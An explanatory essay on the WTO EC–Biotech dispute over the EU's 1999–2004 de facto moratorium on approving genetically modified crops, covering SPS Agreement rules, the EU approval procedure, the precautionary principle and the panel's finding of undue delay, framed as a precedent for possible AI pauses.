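# The EC–Biotech WTO dispute over the European GMO moratorium as a precedent for AI pauses

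## What WTO rules require of a country that restricts a product as risky

*EC–Biotech* is a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over how the European Union, then called the European Communities in WTO documents, treated genetically modified crops. It raised the question of whether a government can hold back a technology indefinitely because nobody yet understands its risks. In 1999 the EU stopped giving final approval to new genetically modified products, though it passed no law requiring this. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained, and in 2006 a three-person WTO panel ruled against the EU on two main points. It found that the EU had applied a general moratorium on approvals, which the WTO (2006) dated from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused undue delay. It also found that nine bans by individual member states, on products the EU had already approved, were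 not based on a risk assessment. The panel did not rule that moratoria are unlawful in themselves. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, pointed out to the UN's trade and development body that the panel also gave no view on whether the crops were safe.

An AI pause is a halt, by law or agreement, to the training, release or approval of some class of AI systems. It would restrict things companies sell across borders, so a trading partner could bring a similar complaint against it. People who propose a pause can learn from *EC–Biotech* how one tribunal reasoned about a halt with no end date.

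A genetically modified crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered, often by inserting a gene from another organism, to give it a trait that ordinary breeding would not easily produce. By 2006 farmers in 22 countries were growing such crops on 102 million hectares, according to Oliva and Zarrilli. Soybean was the most widely grown, followed by maize, cotton and canola. The most common trait was herbicide tolerance, which lets a farmer spray weeds without killing the crop, followed by insect resistance. The EU's legislation at first covered only organisms that could reproduce or pass on genetic material. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, explains that a modified maize plant therefore needed approval but flour milled from it did not.

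### How a dispute runs

Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so a seed company that cannot sell its product abroad has to persuade its own government to bring one. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets out the procedure, which starts with confidential talks between the two governments, called consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel. Panels normally have three members, and citizens of the disputing countries cannot serve unless both sides agree. The panel reads submissions, hears arguments, consults scientific experts if it needs them, and writes a report on the facts and the law.

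A WTO panel is generally supposed to finish its work within six months, and no more than nine months should pass between setting up the panel and circulating its report. *EC–Biotech* took far longer. The United States and Canada asked for consultations on 13 May 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case page kept by the Office of the US Trade Representative. The WTO's summary of the case says the panel was set up on 29 August 2003 and its report was circulated on 29 September 2006, 37 months later. By the time the 1,087-page report came out, the EU had begun approving products again. A halt of two or three years could easily be over before any tribunal ruled on it.

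Either side can appeal, on points of law only, to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members, three of whom hear each case. Reports then go for adoption to the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every WTO member. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), any government, including the loser, could block a ruling by objecting. Under WTO rules, a report is adopted unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The EU did not appeal in *EC–Biotech*, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopted the ruling on 21 November 2006.

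That route has since broken down. The United States refused to agree to new appointments, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body lost the quorum of three it needs to decide appeals (Congressional Research Service, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*). A losing government can still file an appeal, but nobody is there to hear it, so the report cannot be adopted or lead to a recommendation. Miranda and Sanchez (2023), in *Chronicle of a Crisis Foretold*, call this "legal limbo" and compare it to the old GATT system, in which the defendant held a veto.

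Where a ruling does take effect, the panel recommends that the losing government bring its measure into line with the treaty, but does not strike the measure down. The government has 30 days to announce its plans. If it cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time", for which arbitrators use 15 months as a guideline. If it still has not complied when that period ends, the two sides negotiate compensation. The WTO's general introduction, *A unique contribution*, gives the example of tariff cuts on goods the complainant cares about. If they reach no deal within 20 days, the complainant can ask permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. Retaliation has to be equivalent to the trade harm and should fall first on the same sector. The case stays on the Dispute Settlement Body's agenda until the parties resolve it. *EC–Biotech* was still on the agenda in February 2026,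 according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*.

An adopted report binds only the parties to that dispute, according to Taubman (2004) in *The Process*. Its influence on later cases is informal. Bacchus and Lester (2020) argue that Appellate Body rulings do not create precedent in the strict sense, but that their reasoning leads governments to expect the same interpretation in later cases. The United States disagrees, accusing the Appellate Body of turning past rulings into binding precedent. *EC–Biotech* carries less weight than most of the famous cases because it is a panel report that was never appealed. A future panel would consider it carefully but could depart from it.

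### The measure and the level of protection

Most of the argument in *EC–Biotech* concerned the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, "phytosanitary" to plant health. An SPS measure is a rule or procedure that a government applies against one of the risks listed in Annex A(1): pests and diseases that threaten animals or plants; additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed; diseases that animals or plants carry to people; and other damage from pests. Pests include weeds, under a footnote to the annex.

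The purpose of a rule therefore decides whether the treaty covers it. *The SPS Agreement* (2014), a WTO guide for non-lawyers, explains that a limit on fertiliser residue in food is an SPS measure, while a rule to protect farmers who handle fertiliser is not. A health warning on cigarettes is not an SPS measure either, because the danger does not come from food.

Within this field, the treaty distinguishes the level of protection a country chooses from the measure it uses to achieve that level, though public debate tends to confuse the two. Each country sets its own appropriate level of protection, which many governments call the acceptable level of risk. A government may decide to accept almost no chance of a foreign fruit pest reaching its orchards, even if its neighbours are more relaxed, and no panel can require it to accept more risk. A panel can review the measure, such as an import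 ban, an inspection or a compulsory treatment, to decide whether it has a scientific basis and whether a milder one would have achieved the same protection. The treaty constrains the level itself only lightly, by urging governments to consider trade effects when they choose it and by forbidding certain inconsistencies.

### The scientific tests

Article 2.2 forbids governments to maintain an SPS measure "without sufficient scientific evidence". A dispute between the United States and Japan shows how this works. To keep out the codling moth, whose larvae eat into apples and other fruit, Japan required exporters to prove separately for each variety that their pest treatment worked. The United States complained, claiming that one treatment would work for every variety. Dr Ducom, a French expert, told the panel that a few experimental results did show a difference between varieties, though many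 did not, and that the American claim was also an extrapolation.

In 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in the case that "sufficient" evidence must have a rational or objective connection to the measure. How strong the connection must be depends on the case, including the quality and quantity of the evidence. This standard is lower than proof of harm, but Japan still lost on apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts. The Appellate Body also repeated a point from its earlier ruling on hormones in beef, that a responsible government may sometimes act in good faith on a minority opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources".

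Article 5.1 is more specific and requires a government to base its measure on a risk assessment. Annex A(4) defines two kinds, and the difference matters for anything new:

- For pests and diseases, the assessment evaluates how likely the pest is to enter, establish itself and spread, under each of the measures the government might apply, and what biological and economic damage would follow. With imported apples, that means estimating the chance that live moths arrive in a shipment and reach an orchard, first with no treatment and then with fumigation or inspection.
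- For food and feed, it evaluates "the potential for adverse effects" on human or animal health. With pesticide residue on lettuce, that means asking what the residue could do to someone who eats it, at the amounts people actually eat.

The first kind of assessment is more demanding. In an Australian case about salmon, which it later quoted in its ruling on Japan, the Appellate Body held that an assessment must evaluate the probability that a pest will enter. Concluding that entry is possible is not enough, and neither is "some" evaluation of the probability. The results of the assessment must then reasonably support the measure.

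A lack of data may make a complaint under Article 2.2 harder to prove, but it does not release a government from the duty under Article 5.1 to base its measure on a risk assessment. The Japanese rule also covered apricots, pears, plums and quince, on which almost nobody had done experiments. Brazil, which took part as a third country, argued that the lack of evidence was itself proof that the measure had no scientific basis. The panel in that dispute did not go so far, and found that it had too little evidence to conclude that Japan had breached Article 2.2 for those fruits. The Appellate Body said the panel still had to ask whether Japan had met Article 5.1.

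### Consistency and milder alternatives

Article 5.5 deals with governments that are strict about one risk and relaxed about a similar one. Suppose a country bans imported soft cheese because of traces of a bacterium but lets its own smoked fish be sold with far more of it. The difference in treatment is open to challenge only if it is arbitrary or unjustifiable and also results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. When members draw up guidelines on the subject, they must allow for the special character of health risks that people take on voluntarily.

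Under Article 5.6 a measure may not be more trade-restrictive than the chosen level of protection requires. The WTO's guide gives the example of an exotic pest that could arrive with imported goods. The government could ban the imports or make the exporter fumigate them. If both reduce the risk to the level the government accepts, it should choose fumigation. A complainant under this article must identify an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection, and is significantly less restrictive.

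The second condition gives a cautious government considerable latitude, because fewer milder measures can achieve a stricter level of protection. In the Japanese case, the United States proposed testing the treatment once for each type of fruit instead of once for each variety. The panel agreed that this was feasible and much less burdensome, but it was not convinced that the alternative would give Japan its chosen level of protection. The argument therefore failed, and the Appellate Body left that finding in place.

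### Acting before the evidence is in

Article 5.7 is the provision for a government that wants to act first and learn later. It operates as a qualified exemption from the duty in Article 2.2 to have sufficient evidence. The Appellate Body's ruling on Japan sets out four conditions for such a provisional measure:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information that is available.
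3. It seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

A measure that fails to meet any one of the conditions fails. If laboratories reported an unfamiliar toxin in imported rice and nobody yet knew what dose was harmful, a government could suspend imports based on the first results and on what other countries had done. It would then have to commission studies of the toxin and review the suspension as results came in.

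Each condition has a more exact meaning than its wording suggests. In a 2003 case about Japanese restrictions on American apples, which Oliva and Zarrilli quote, the Appellate Body held that evidence is "insufficient" when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, in quantitative or qualitative terms. Scientific disagreement or remaining doubts are not enough by themselves. A government must try to obtain more information, but it does not breach this duty if its research produces no answer. The research does have to address the risk in question. Japan failed the third condition because the information it had collected did not address whether varieties of fruit respond differently to treatment.

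Japan also failed the fourth requirement, to review the measure within a reasonable period. The treaty sets no deadline for this review. A reasonable period depends on how hard the missing information is to obtain and on the character of the measure. The EU, a third party in the dispute, argued that four years was not too long. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Japan had taken too long, because the necessary information would have been relatively easy to collect. A government facing a harder scientific problem would presumably get more time. Article 5.7 sets no end date for a provisional measure, so one could last for many years, as long as somebody is seeking the missing information and the government reviews the measure in light of it.

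### Deciding without undue delay

While the articles above cover the content of a restriction, Article 8 and Annex C(1)(a) cover how a government runs its procedures. If a product needs checking or approval before sale, the government must begin and complete the procedure "without undue delay" and treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones. For example, if a foreign company applies to sell a new sweetener, the food agency may ask for toxicity studies and take the time to read them, but it may not delay the application because ministers would rather avoid the decision. Related clauses require the agency to publish its standard processing period or tell the applicant how long to expect, to report promptly what is missing from an application, and to explain delays when asked.

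Annex C gives no deadline and does not define "undue delay". No panel had interpreted the phrase before *EC–Biotech*, as Wüger noted while the ruling was still pending. But the complainants and the EU agreed that the reasons for a delay mattered as well as its length.

### Neighbouring treaties and the precautionary principle

The GATT, the general treaty on trade in goods, forbids import bans and quotas, as well as discrimination between foreign suppliers or between imported and domestic products. Article XX(b) makes an exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", provided they are not a cover for discrimination or protectionism. A measure that satisfies the SPS Agreement is presumed to meet the GATT's health rules too.

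The TBT Agreement, on technical barriers to trade, covers technical regulations, standards and conformity checks for goods outside the SPS field, from car safety to toy labels. It also forbids unnecessary obstacles to trade but accepts a wider range of aims, including environmental protection and national security. The main difference, according to Peel, Nelson and Godden in *GMO Trade Wars*, is that the TBT Agreement treats scientific information as one relevant consideration and does not require a government to conduct a formal risk assessment before it regulates. This is why the complainants in *EC–Biotech* wanted the SPS Agreement to apply as widely as possible. Services fall under a separate treaty, the GATS, which, like the GATT, contains exceptions for national security.

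None of these treaties uses the phrase "precautionary principle", although the EU relied heavily on the principle. It concerns what to do about a possible serious harm when the science is uncertain, and versions of it differ greatly in strength. On the weak version, which governments endorsed in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective action against a serious threat. This removes one objection to acting but doesn't settle how much to do. On the strong version, an activity should not go ahead until the people who want it have shown that it is safe, however long that takes.

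The Appellate Body has found the precautionary principle reflected in parts of the SPS Agreement, especially Article 5.7, but has refused to let a government use it to excuse a measure that breaks the agreement's other rules. Article 5.7 is close to the weak version of the principle, but it also requires a government that acts on insufficient evidence to seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Less obviously, the strong version also has a place, because a system of approval before sale already puts the burden on the applicant. Under the EU's system, authorities could approve a genetically modified product only if they concluded, after a risk assessment, that it posed no risk to health or the environment. The three complainants objected that the EU had stopped operating this system, and did not ask the panel to condemn the legislation that created it.

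## 1990 to 2004: how the EU stopped approving genetically modified crops

The approval system that the EU stopped operating came from *Council Directive 90/220/EEC*, which the Council of the European Communities adopted in April 1990. A directive is an EU law that member states carry out through their own legislation. This one covered field trials as well as sales, but only the rules on sales mattered in the dispute. Once a company had consent to sell a product in one state, it could sell it in all of them, so the procedure let every government object first.

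### The approval procedure

Two EU institutions took part alongside the national authorities. The European Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes laws and administers them. The Council is where ministers from the member governments vote. An application went through these steps:

1. The company applied to the authority of the state where it planned to sell the product first. It had to include its own assessment of the risks to health and the environment.
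2. That authority had 90 days either to reject the application or to send it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. The clock stopped whenever the authority was waiting for more information from the company.
3. The Commission passed the file to the other states, which had 60 days to object and had to give reasons. If nobody objected, the first state gave its written consent and the product could go on sale.
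4. If a state maintained an objection, the decision moved to EU level. The Commission asked one of its scientific committees for an opinion, which the directive did not require but which became routine.
5. The Commission put a draft decision to a regulatory committee of representatives from the member states. If the committee supported the draft by a qualified majority, meaning a set number of votes weighted by country, the Commission adopted it.
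6. If the committee opposed the draft or could not agree on an opinion, the Commission had to send a proposal to the Council "without delay". The Council also decided by qualified majority.
7. If the Council had not acted within three months, the Commission adopted the proposal itself.
8. After a favourable decision, the state that had received the application gave the final written consent.

A separate clause let a state provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory. Six governments based national bans on this clause and a similar one in a later food law, and the panel ruled on those bans too.

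### Where an application could stall

A qualified majority was 62 votes out of 87, so 26 votes could block one. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg had 30 votes between them, enough to stop both the committee and the Council from approving anything. But rejecting a proposal also took 62 votes, and after three months of deadlock the Commission was supposed to approve the product anyway. A blocking minority could therefore only delay an approval unless the Commission, or the state handling the application, also failed to act.

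USTR's *First Submission of the United States* (2004), a brief to the panel, traces where each application stopped. It is one side's account, and the EU attributed many of the delays to legitimate requests for more information. But Wüger, who took no side, also found that applications got stuck at several stages and that the procedure had no overall time limit.

Nine applications submitted between 1995 and 2000 were still with the national authorities that first received them when the directive expired in October 2002. Each request for information stopped the 90-day clock, so an authority could hold a file for years without formally missing its deadline. The United States maintained that the companies had answered every question.

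Seven more applications stopped at the Commission. Each had favourable opinions from the member state that first assessed it and from the Commission's Scientific Committee on Plants, but the Commission did not send a draft decision to the regulatory committee, and the directive set no deadline for doing so. One was a herbicide-tolerant fodder beet that Denmark's authority had recommended.

Two types of cotton got one step further. Monsanto had applied in Spain for approval of an insect-resistant type in December 1996 and a herbicide-tolerant one in June 1997. The scientific committee cleared both in July 1998, but the regulatory committee turned them down on 11 February 1999. The Commission should then have gone to the Council, but did not. The same had happened in late 1998 to a tomato with a longer shelf life and a type of maize, and their developers withdrew them.

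France blocked two types of oilseed rape at the last step. It had received the applications in April 1995 and forwarded them with favourable opinions, and the Commission approved both in June 1997. The directive then required France to give its written consent, but the United States complained that France had withheld it for more than five years.

### From the food scares to June 1999

During the 1990s many Europeans lost confidence in the officials who regulated their food. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) describes how British authorities at first insisted that people could not catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease", from beef. By 1996 evidence linked infected beef to a similar human disease. In 1999 inspectors found high levels of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in Belgian meat and eggs. Genetic modification had caused neither problem,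 but the suspicion extended to modified food. Groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were also campaigning against modified crops on environmental grounds.

In its brief to the WTO panel (European Communities, 2004), the EU said that national authorities disagreed about what a risk assessment should examine and that the 1990 directive gave them no common criteria. The directive also did not provide for monitoring crops after approval, though much of the scientific debate was about long-term effects on wildlife and ecosystems. Several governments said they could not vote for new products until the law dealt with these problems. The Commission proposed amendments on 23 February 1998, according to EU Monitor's *Amendment of Directive 90/220/EEC* (1998).

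The last approval under the old directive came in October 1998. The EU counted 18 products that had received final consent by then, while the United States counted 12. On 22 December, environment ministers agreed to start interpreting the existing law as if it already included parts of the proposed amendments, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service.

The ministers met again in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 and reached political agreement on the amendments, with France, Ireland and Italy abstaining. edie's *EU*, a news report from just after the meeting, lists the main changes: approvals would last no more than ten years, authorities could consider ethics as well as science, and rules on labelling and traceability would become stricter. Traceability means keeping records so that inspectors can follow a product through the supply chain. The British minister Michael Meacher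 told Parliament that risk assessments would now also cover indirect and delayed effects (Hansard, 1999).

Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg issued a declaration calling on the Commission to submit full draft rules on the labelling and traceability of genetically modified organisms and products derived from them. Until the EU adopted such rules, the five governments said, they would use their powers to get new approvals suspended for both growing and selling the crops. They cited the need for tighter risk assessment suited to European ecosystems, the need to restore public and market confidence, and "preventive and precautionary principles". *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), on the Danish parliament's EU website, eu.dk, reproduces the declaration.

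Seven other governments (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) made a softer declaration that did not announce a suspension. They promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" to applications and said they would apply the principles of the agreed amendments early, as far as the law allowed. But they also said they would authorise no product until it had been shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment, which is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle. Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom signed neither text.

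No legal act ordered a halt to approvals. The directive stayed in force, and the declarations stated what governments intended to do. People close to the Council told edie that an official moratorium was not legally possible, but that new approvals were very unlikely for about two years. Interest groups therefore interpreted the same meeting in opposite ways. Greenpeace welcomed a "de facto moratorium". In *European bioindustries call for a transparent approval system for genetically modified products* (1999), the industry association EuropaBio welcomed the ministers' decision not to introduce a moratorium, but deplored some states' refusal to approve anything new.

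The Commission did not want a general suspension either. Some of the governments calling for one had sent the Commission applications and recommended approving them. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* reports that Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, wrote to ask these governments whether they now planned to consult the companies about withdrawing the applications.

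### The Commission's guidelines on precaution

In April 1999 the Council had asked the Commission, the EU's executive, for clear guidelines on the precautionary principle. The Commission published them on 2 February 2000, seven months after the two declarations, as the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*. The guidelines were not binding, but they show what the Commission considered a proper use of precaution.

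The Commission wanted governments to start by identifying a possible harm and having scientists evaluate it as completely as they could. Precaution becomes relevant if the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain. Any resulting measure should then be:

- proportional to the chosen level of protection;
- non-discriminatory;
- consistent with similar measures already taken;
- based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting;
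- subject to review as the science develops;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The moratorium fits this scheme badly from the start, because scientists had already evaluated many of the products. According to the American brief, the Scientific Committee on Plants had found no evidence that any of the nine products held up at the Commission was likely to cause harm. In their declaration, the five governments did not argue that the committee had examined too little about any particular product. They could have tried to make that case, since scientists disagreed about long-term effects and the Commission accepted that officials may take account of a credible scientific minority.

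Whether the moratorium was proportionate is more debatable. The Commission wrote that a total ban may be excessive in some cases and the only possible response in others, and that governments should consider milder options such as tighter controls or provisional limits. Approving a crop and then monitoring it would have been milder, though the EU could fairly say that the 1990 directive did not provide for this. But many applicants, Wüger reports, agreed to meet some of the new requirements before they became law, and they still got no approvals.

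The halt did not single out foreign companies. A potato whose developer had applied in Sweden was held up along with Monsanto's cotton. But the Commission also considers it discrimination to treat different situations alike without an objective reason, and the halt covered crops as different as cotton, maize and chicory, regardless of which gene they carried or how farmers or food companies meant to use them.

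Consistency was the moratorium's weakest point. Crops approved before October 1998 stayed on the market, and Margot Wallström, Bjerregaard's successor, said in 2001 that many of the 13 products then pending were varieties of the first 11 and "essentially the same products." By May 2004 companies had also put 13 foods on the market through a simplified route in a 1997 regulation on novel foods. This route was open to foods that were made from a modified crop but no longer contained modified organisms, if a national authority found them substantially equivalent to existing foods.

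The five governments mentioned public confidence in their declaration but did not compare costs and benefits. The Commission agreed that a government may consider what the public will accept.

The Commission set no fixed end date for precautionary measures. A measure could last as long as the science remained incomplete and the risk seemed too high to impose on society, but governments had to keep research going and re-examine the measure as results came in. The Commission also ruled out budget constraints and "political priorities" as excuses for excessive delay. The five governments had instead tied their suspension to the passage of a law. The EU did fund research, and told the panel that it had spent over €70 million since 1982 on the possible effects of modified organisms, but nobody had to reconsider the halt in light of the findings.

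The last criterion was responsibility for producing evidence of safety. The directive already placed this on applicants, which the Commission considered a normal way of applying precaution. During the moratorium, a company could produce the evidence, satisfy the scientific committee and still get no decision, because the five governments were waiting for labelling and traceability rules that no applicant could supply.

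A halt of the same length might have met most of these criteria if the governments had named the scientific questions they wanted answered, commissioned the studies and set dates to review the results.

Members of the Commission criticised the moratorium more bluntly. Wallström called it "illegal and not justified" in July 2000. In October 2001 she said that there was no other EU legislation under which "we just simply decline to take a decision". She was criticising the member states, but the Commission was also declining to act. It had not sent drafts to the regulatory committee or proposals to the Council, so the three-month period after which it could approve a product by itself never began. It may have held back because forcing approvals through would have meant overriding a large group of governments on a subject that worried their voters. The EU later pointed out to the panel that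 no company had sued the EU institutions over these products at the European Court of Justice.

### New laws and the first new approval

The amendments agreed in Luxembourg became the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC*, dated 12 March 2001. It gave national authorities common principles for assessing risk, required companies to have a plan for monitoring each product after approval, and included provisions on labelling and traceability. Member states had until 17 October 2002 to write it into national law. Applications still pending on that day came under the new rules, and companies had until 17 January 2003 to add the extra information these required. Some did, while others let their applications lapse. Authorities then had to reassess the updated applications, which took more time.

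The Commission had hoped to restart approvals sooner. In July 2000 it adopted what its officials later called an "interim approach", but no approvals followed. A year later it proposed the separate labelling and traceability rules that the five governments had demanded. David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumer protection, predicted that the rules would help to lift the moratorium.

The EU adopted them on 22 September 2003 as two regulations, which, unlike directives, apply directly in every member state. Regulation 1829/2003 covers modified food and animal feed. It abolished the simplified route for substantially equivalent foods and made the new European Food Safety Authority responsible for assessing risks. Regulation 1830/2003 covers labelling and traceability. Together, as the Congressional Research Service explains, they required labels on most food and feed made from modified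 crops, even if no trace of the modification remained detectable. Products that accidentally contained up to 0.9% of an approved modified crop were exempt, as were meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten modified feed. Companies had to keep records from the farm to the consumer. The rules took effect in April 2004.

These laws met the condition the five governments had set in 1999, but some of them were still not ready to end the moratorium. When agriculture ministers approved the traceability plan in July 2003, the French minister, Hervé Gaymard, reportedly said further conditions had to be met before the moratorium could end. Italian officials reportedly said nobody had decided to lift it. The moratorium had never been a legal act, so it had no clause ending it once the laws were in place.

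By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had begun their WTO complaint. The Congressional Research Service reported that American maize exports to the EU averaged about $300 million a year in the three years before the halt and less than a tenth of that during it. American farmers were growing varieties that the EU had not approved, and exporters could not easily separate these from the approved ones.

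The first new approval came in May 2004, when Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweet maize made by the Swiss company Syngenta, was approved for food use only. The Dutch authorities had received the application in February 1999, and the EU's Scientific Committee on Food had cleared the product in April 2002. The Commission made the decision itself because governments still could not agree. Wüger noted in early 2006 that every approval since the halt had been made this way, as the Council regularly failed to reach a majority either for or against. The Commission could have used the same power over crops at any time since 1990.

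### Why the dates differ

Sources date the moratorium in at least four ways, because it had no official beginning or end. Each date corresponds to a real event:

| Date | Event | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 (start) | Last approval under Directive 90/220 | The United States in its complaint; the Congressional Research Service |
| June 1999 (start) | Declaration by the five governments | The panel |
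| August 2003 (end) | The WTO set up the panel | The panel |
| May 2004 (end) | Approval of Bt-11 sweet maize | The Congressional Research Service |

Applications were already stalling before the June 1999 declaration, which supports dating the moratorium from 1998. The regulatory committee rejected the tomato in late 1998 and the two cottons in February 1999, and the Commission took none of these applications further. But a gap of a few months between approvals does not by itself prove that anyone had decided to stop them. The declaration is the earliest public evidence of a shared policy.

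The panel judged the situation as it stood in August 2003, when the WTO set it up. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed information service on environmental treaties, the panel found that a general de facto moratorium was in effect at that time. It was general because it applied to every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. Nothing changed in Brussels that month, and approvals did not resume until May 2004.

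Some accounts mix these dates. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, attributes the complainants' starting date of October 1998 to the panel. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* gives both 1998 to 2004 and October 1998 to August 2003. The official case summary that USTR reproduces has the panel's dates.

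## 2003 to 2006: the ruling that the moratorium caused undue delay

The United States, Canada and Argentina alleged before the panel both a general moratorium on approvals, covering every application, and failures to deal with particular applications, such as Monsanto's for its two types of cotton. A complainant that could not prove a general policy might still win on individual products.

The EU denied that any moratorium had existed, so the panel had to settle that question before it could consider whether the policy was lawful.

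### The complainants' case

The WTO panel's full report, *European Communities* (2006), sets out the American argument. The United States cited the lack of approvals since October 1998, the five governments' declaration, and EU officials' repeated public statements about the moratorium. David Byrne, the health commissioner, said in June 2000 that governments' reluctance had caused "a complete standstill", and in February 2003 he told them that "we must lift the moratorium". His spokeswoman said it had "no legal basis". A Commission fact sheet from July 2003 mentioned a future "resumption" of authorisations, which the United States took as an admission that they had stopped.

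The United States also had to explain how something unwritten could be a "measure" under the SPS Agreement. It pointed out that the treaty's definition includes "requirements and procedures", which need not be in writing, and that the word "include" shows that the list is incomplete. If the EU had openly amended its laws to suspend approvals indefinitely, the amendment would undoubtedly have been a measure. The United States argued that a government should not escape the treaty by doing the same thing without publishing it.

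The complainants argued that the EU had broken the SPS Agreement by imposing the moratorium without a supporting risk assessment or sufficient scientific evidence, by never publishing it, and by causing undue delay. On delay, the United States cited the dictionary, where "undue" can mean both unjustifiable and excessive. It conceded that individual cases might be hard to judge, but argued that an indefinite suspension of every application, with no scientific justification, had to count as undue delay.

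The United States later reviewed the questions that national authorities had asked the companies and argued that many had little to do with real risks. Some authorities had asked for long-term toxicity tests on products that had shown no effect in short-term tests. Others wanted companies to prove that a hybrid was safe without using the data on its parent plants, or asked vaguely for more information on environmental effects.

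### The EU's reply

The EU first objected that the complaints were too vague to answer, because they named no law or decree that had brought the moratorium into force. Canada replied that the EU could not use its own lack of transparency to protect itself from the complaints. The panel rejected the objection. It accepted that a complainant may be limited in how precisely it can describe an informal measure, and found that the EU had enough information to start preparing a defence.

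The EU "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, the WTO said when it released the ruling. The EU maintained that the processing of applications had "continued without interruption" and that nobody had systematically stalled them. It gave the panel a history of each product to show that every delay had its own explanation, usually scientific or technical. It argued that genetic modification was a young and complex technology and that authorities were being prudent when they kept asking questions.

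The EU also made two legal arguments. The first, as Oliva and Zarrilli summarise it, was that a practice not based on any formal or informal instrument cannot be a measure under the WTO agreements. The second was that even if some delays under the 1990 directive did amount to a moratorium, they must have ended when Directive 2001/18 began to apply in October 2002, seven months before the United States and Canada began their case.

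The product histories were the most promising part of this defence, because a single delay often has a plausible innocent explanation. But the EU needed one for every application over the same four years, while its own commissioners were telling the press that approvals had stopped.

### How the panel proved an unwritten policy

The panel first asked whether member states and the Commission could have prevented approvals in the ways the complainants described. The approval procedure clearly allowed this at several steps. Canada wanted the panel to add another way, in which the Commission refused to approve a product after the Council had missed its deadline. The panel declined, partly because it had no evidence that this had ever happened.

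The panel then considered whether the five governments and the Commission had intended to stop approvals. For the five governments, the declaration of June 1999 was direct evidence. The Commission's intention was harder to establish, since it had criticised the moratorium in public and had never announced that it would hold anything back. The panel linked the Commission to the five governments by looking at what it knew. Argentina, commenting on a draft of the ruling, cited 14 passages about the Commission's awareness that the five governments intended to stop approvals and had the votes to do it. A Commission official who expected a draft approval to fail had little reason to submit it. On this account, the moratorium did not require an agreement between the Commission and the five governments. InforMEA similarly reports the panel's conclusion that the five governments, the Commission or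 both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act.

The panel then confirmed that there had been no approvals in the period. It reviewed documents and statements about this from the Commission, the Council, the European Parliament and national officials, along with statements by EU representatives at the WTO. It also looked at how the five governments had voted and at their objections to favourable assessments by other countries' authorities.

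The longest part of the panel's inquiry was its review of the individual application files, which takes up about 140 pages of the WTO report. For each application, the panel asked whether its history was "consistent with" a general moratorium. After seeing the draft, the EU asked the panel to add a sentence saying that "consistent with" meant only that the facts did not contradict the complainants' theory, not that they supported it. The United States replied that the files should be read together with the other evidence, and that they also disproved the EU's claim that the product histories showed there had been no moratorium. The panel refused to add the sentence but adjusted its wording for clarity.

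The EU had a reasonable point about single files. A committee might be slow to forward an application because of a secret policy or because of an unanswered question about toxicity, and no one can tell which from the delay alone. Canada admitted that both explanations might fit the history of one product, a modified potato. But the panel had evidence beyond any single file: a public declaration of intent, a group of governments with enough votes to carry it out, years without an approval, and officials who described the result as a moratorium. Given that evidence, it matters a good deal that file after file had stopped in a way that fitted the declared policy.

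This reasoning makes an unwritten halt fairly easy to challenge if officials talk about it. The complainants would have had a much harder case to prove if the five ministers had said nothing in June 1999 and the commissioners had kept to the official line that each case was under review.

### A decision about procedure

After finding that the moratorium existed, the panel had to decide whether it was a sanitary or phytosanitary (SPS) measure. It held that the EU's approval procedures were SPS measures because the EU applied them against risks listed in the SPS Agreement. The United States argued that the moratorium was part of that approval system and therefore also an SPS measure, but the panel disagreed.

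It considered three descriptions that would have made the moratorium more than a delay:

- a decision to reject every application, or one that settled in advance that they would all fail;
- an effective ban on marketing the products;
- a new approval procedure, or an amendment to the existing one.

The panel accepted none of these. In its view, the EU had chosen to delay final decisions on product approvals, which was a choice about how to operate its existing procedures. The EU had not applied the moratorium to achieve its chosen level of protection against health or environmental risks, so the moratorium was not itself an SPS measure.

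The distinction resembles the one between refusing a building permit and leaving the application in a drawer. The owner cannot build in either case, but only the refusal is a judgment about the building. Similarly, European legislation already banned the sale of a modified crop until it was approved, and the complainants had not challenged that legislation. The moratorium only lengthened the wait for approval.

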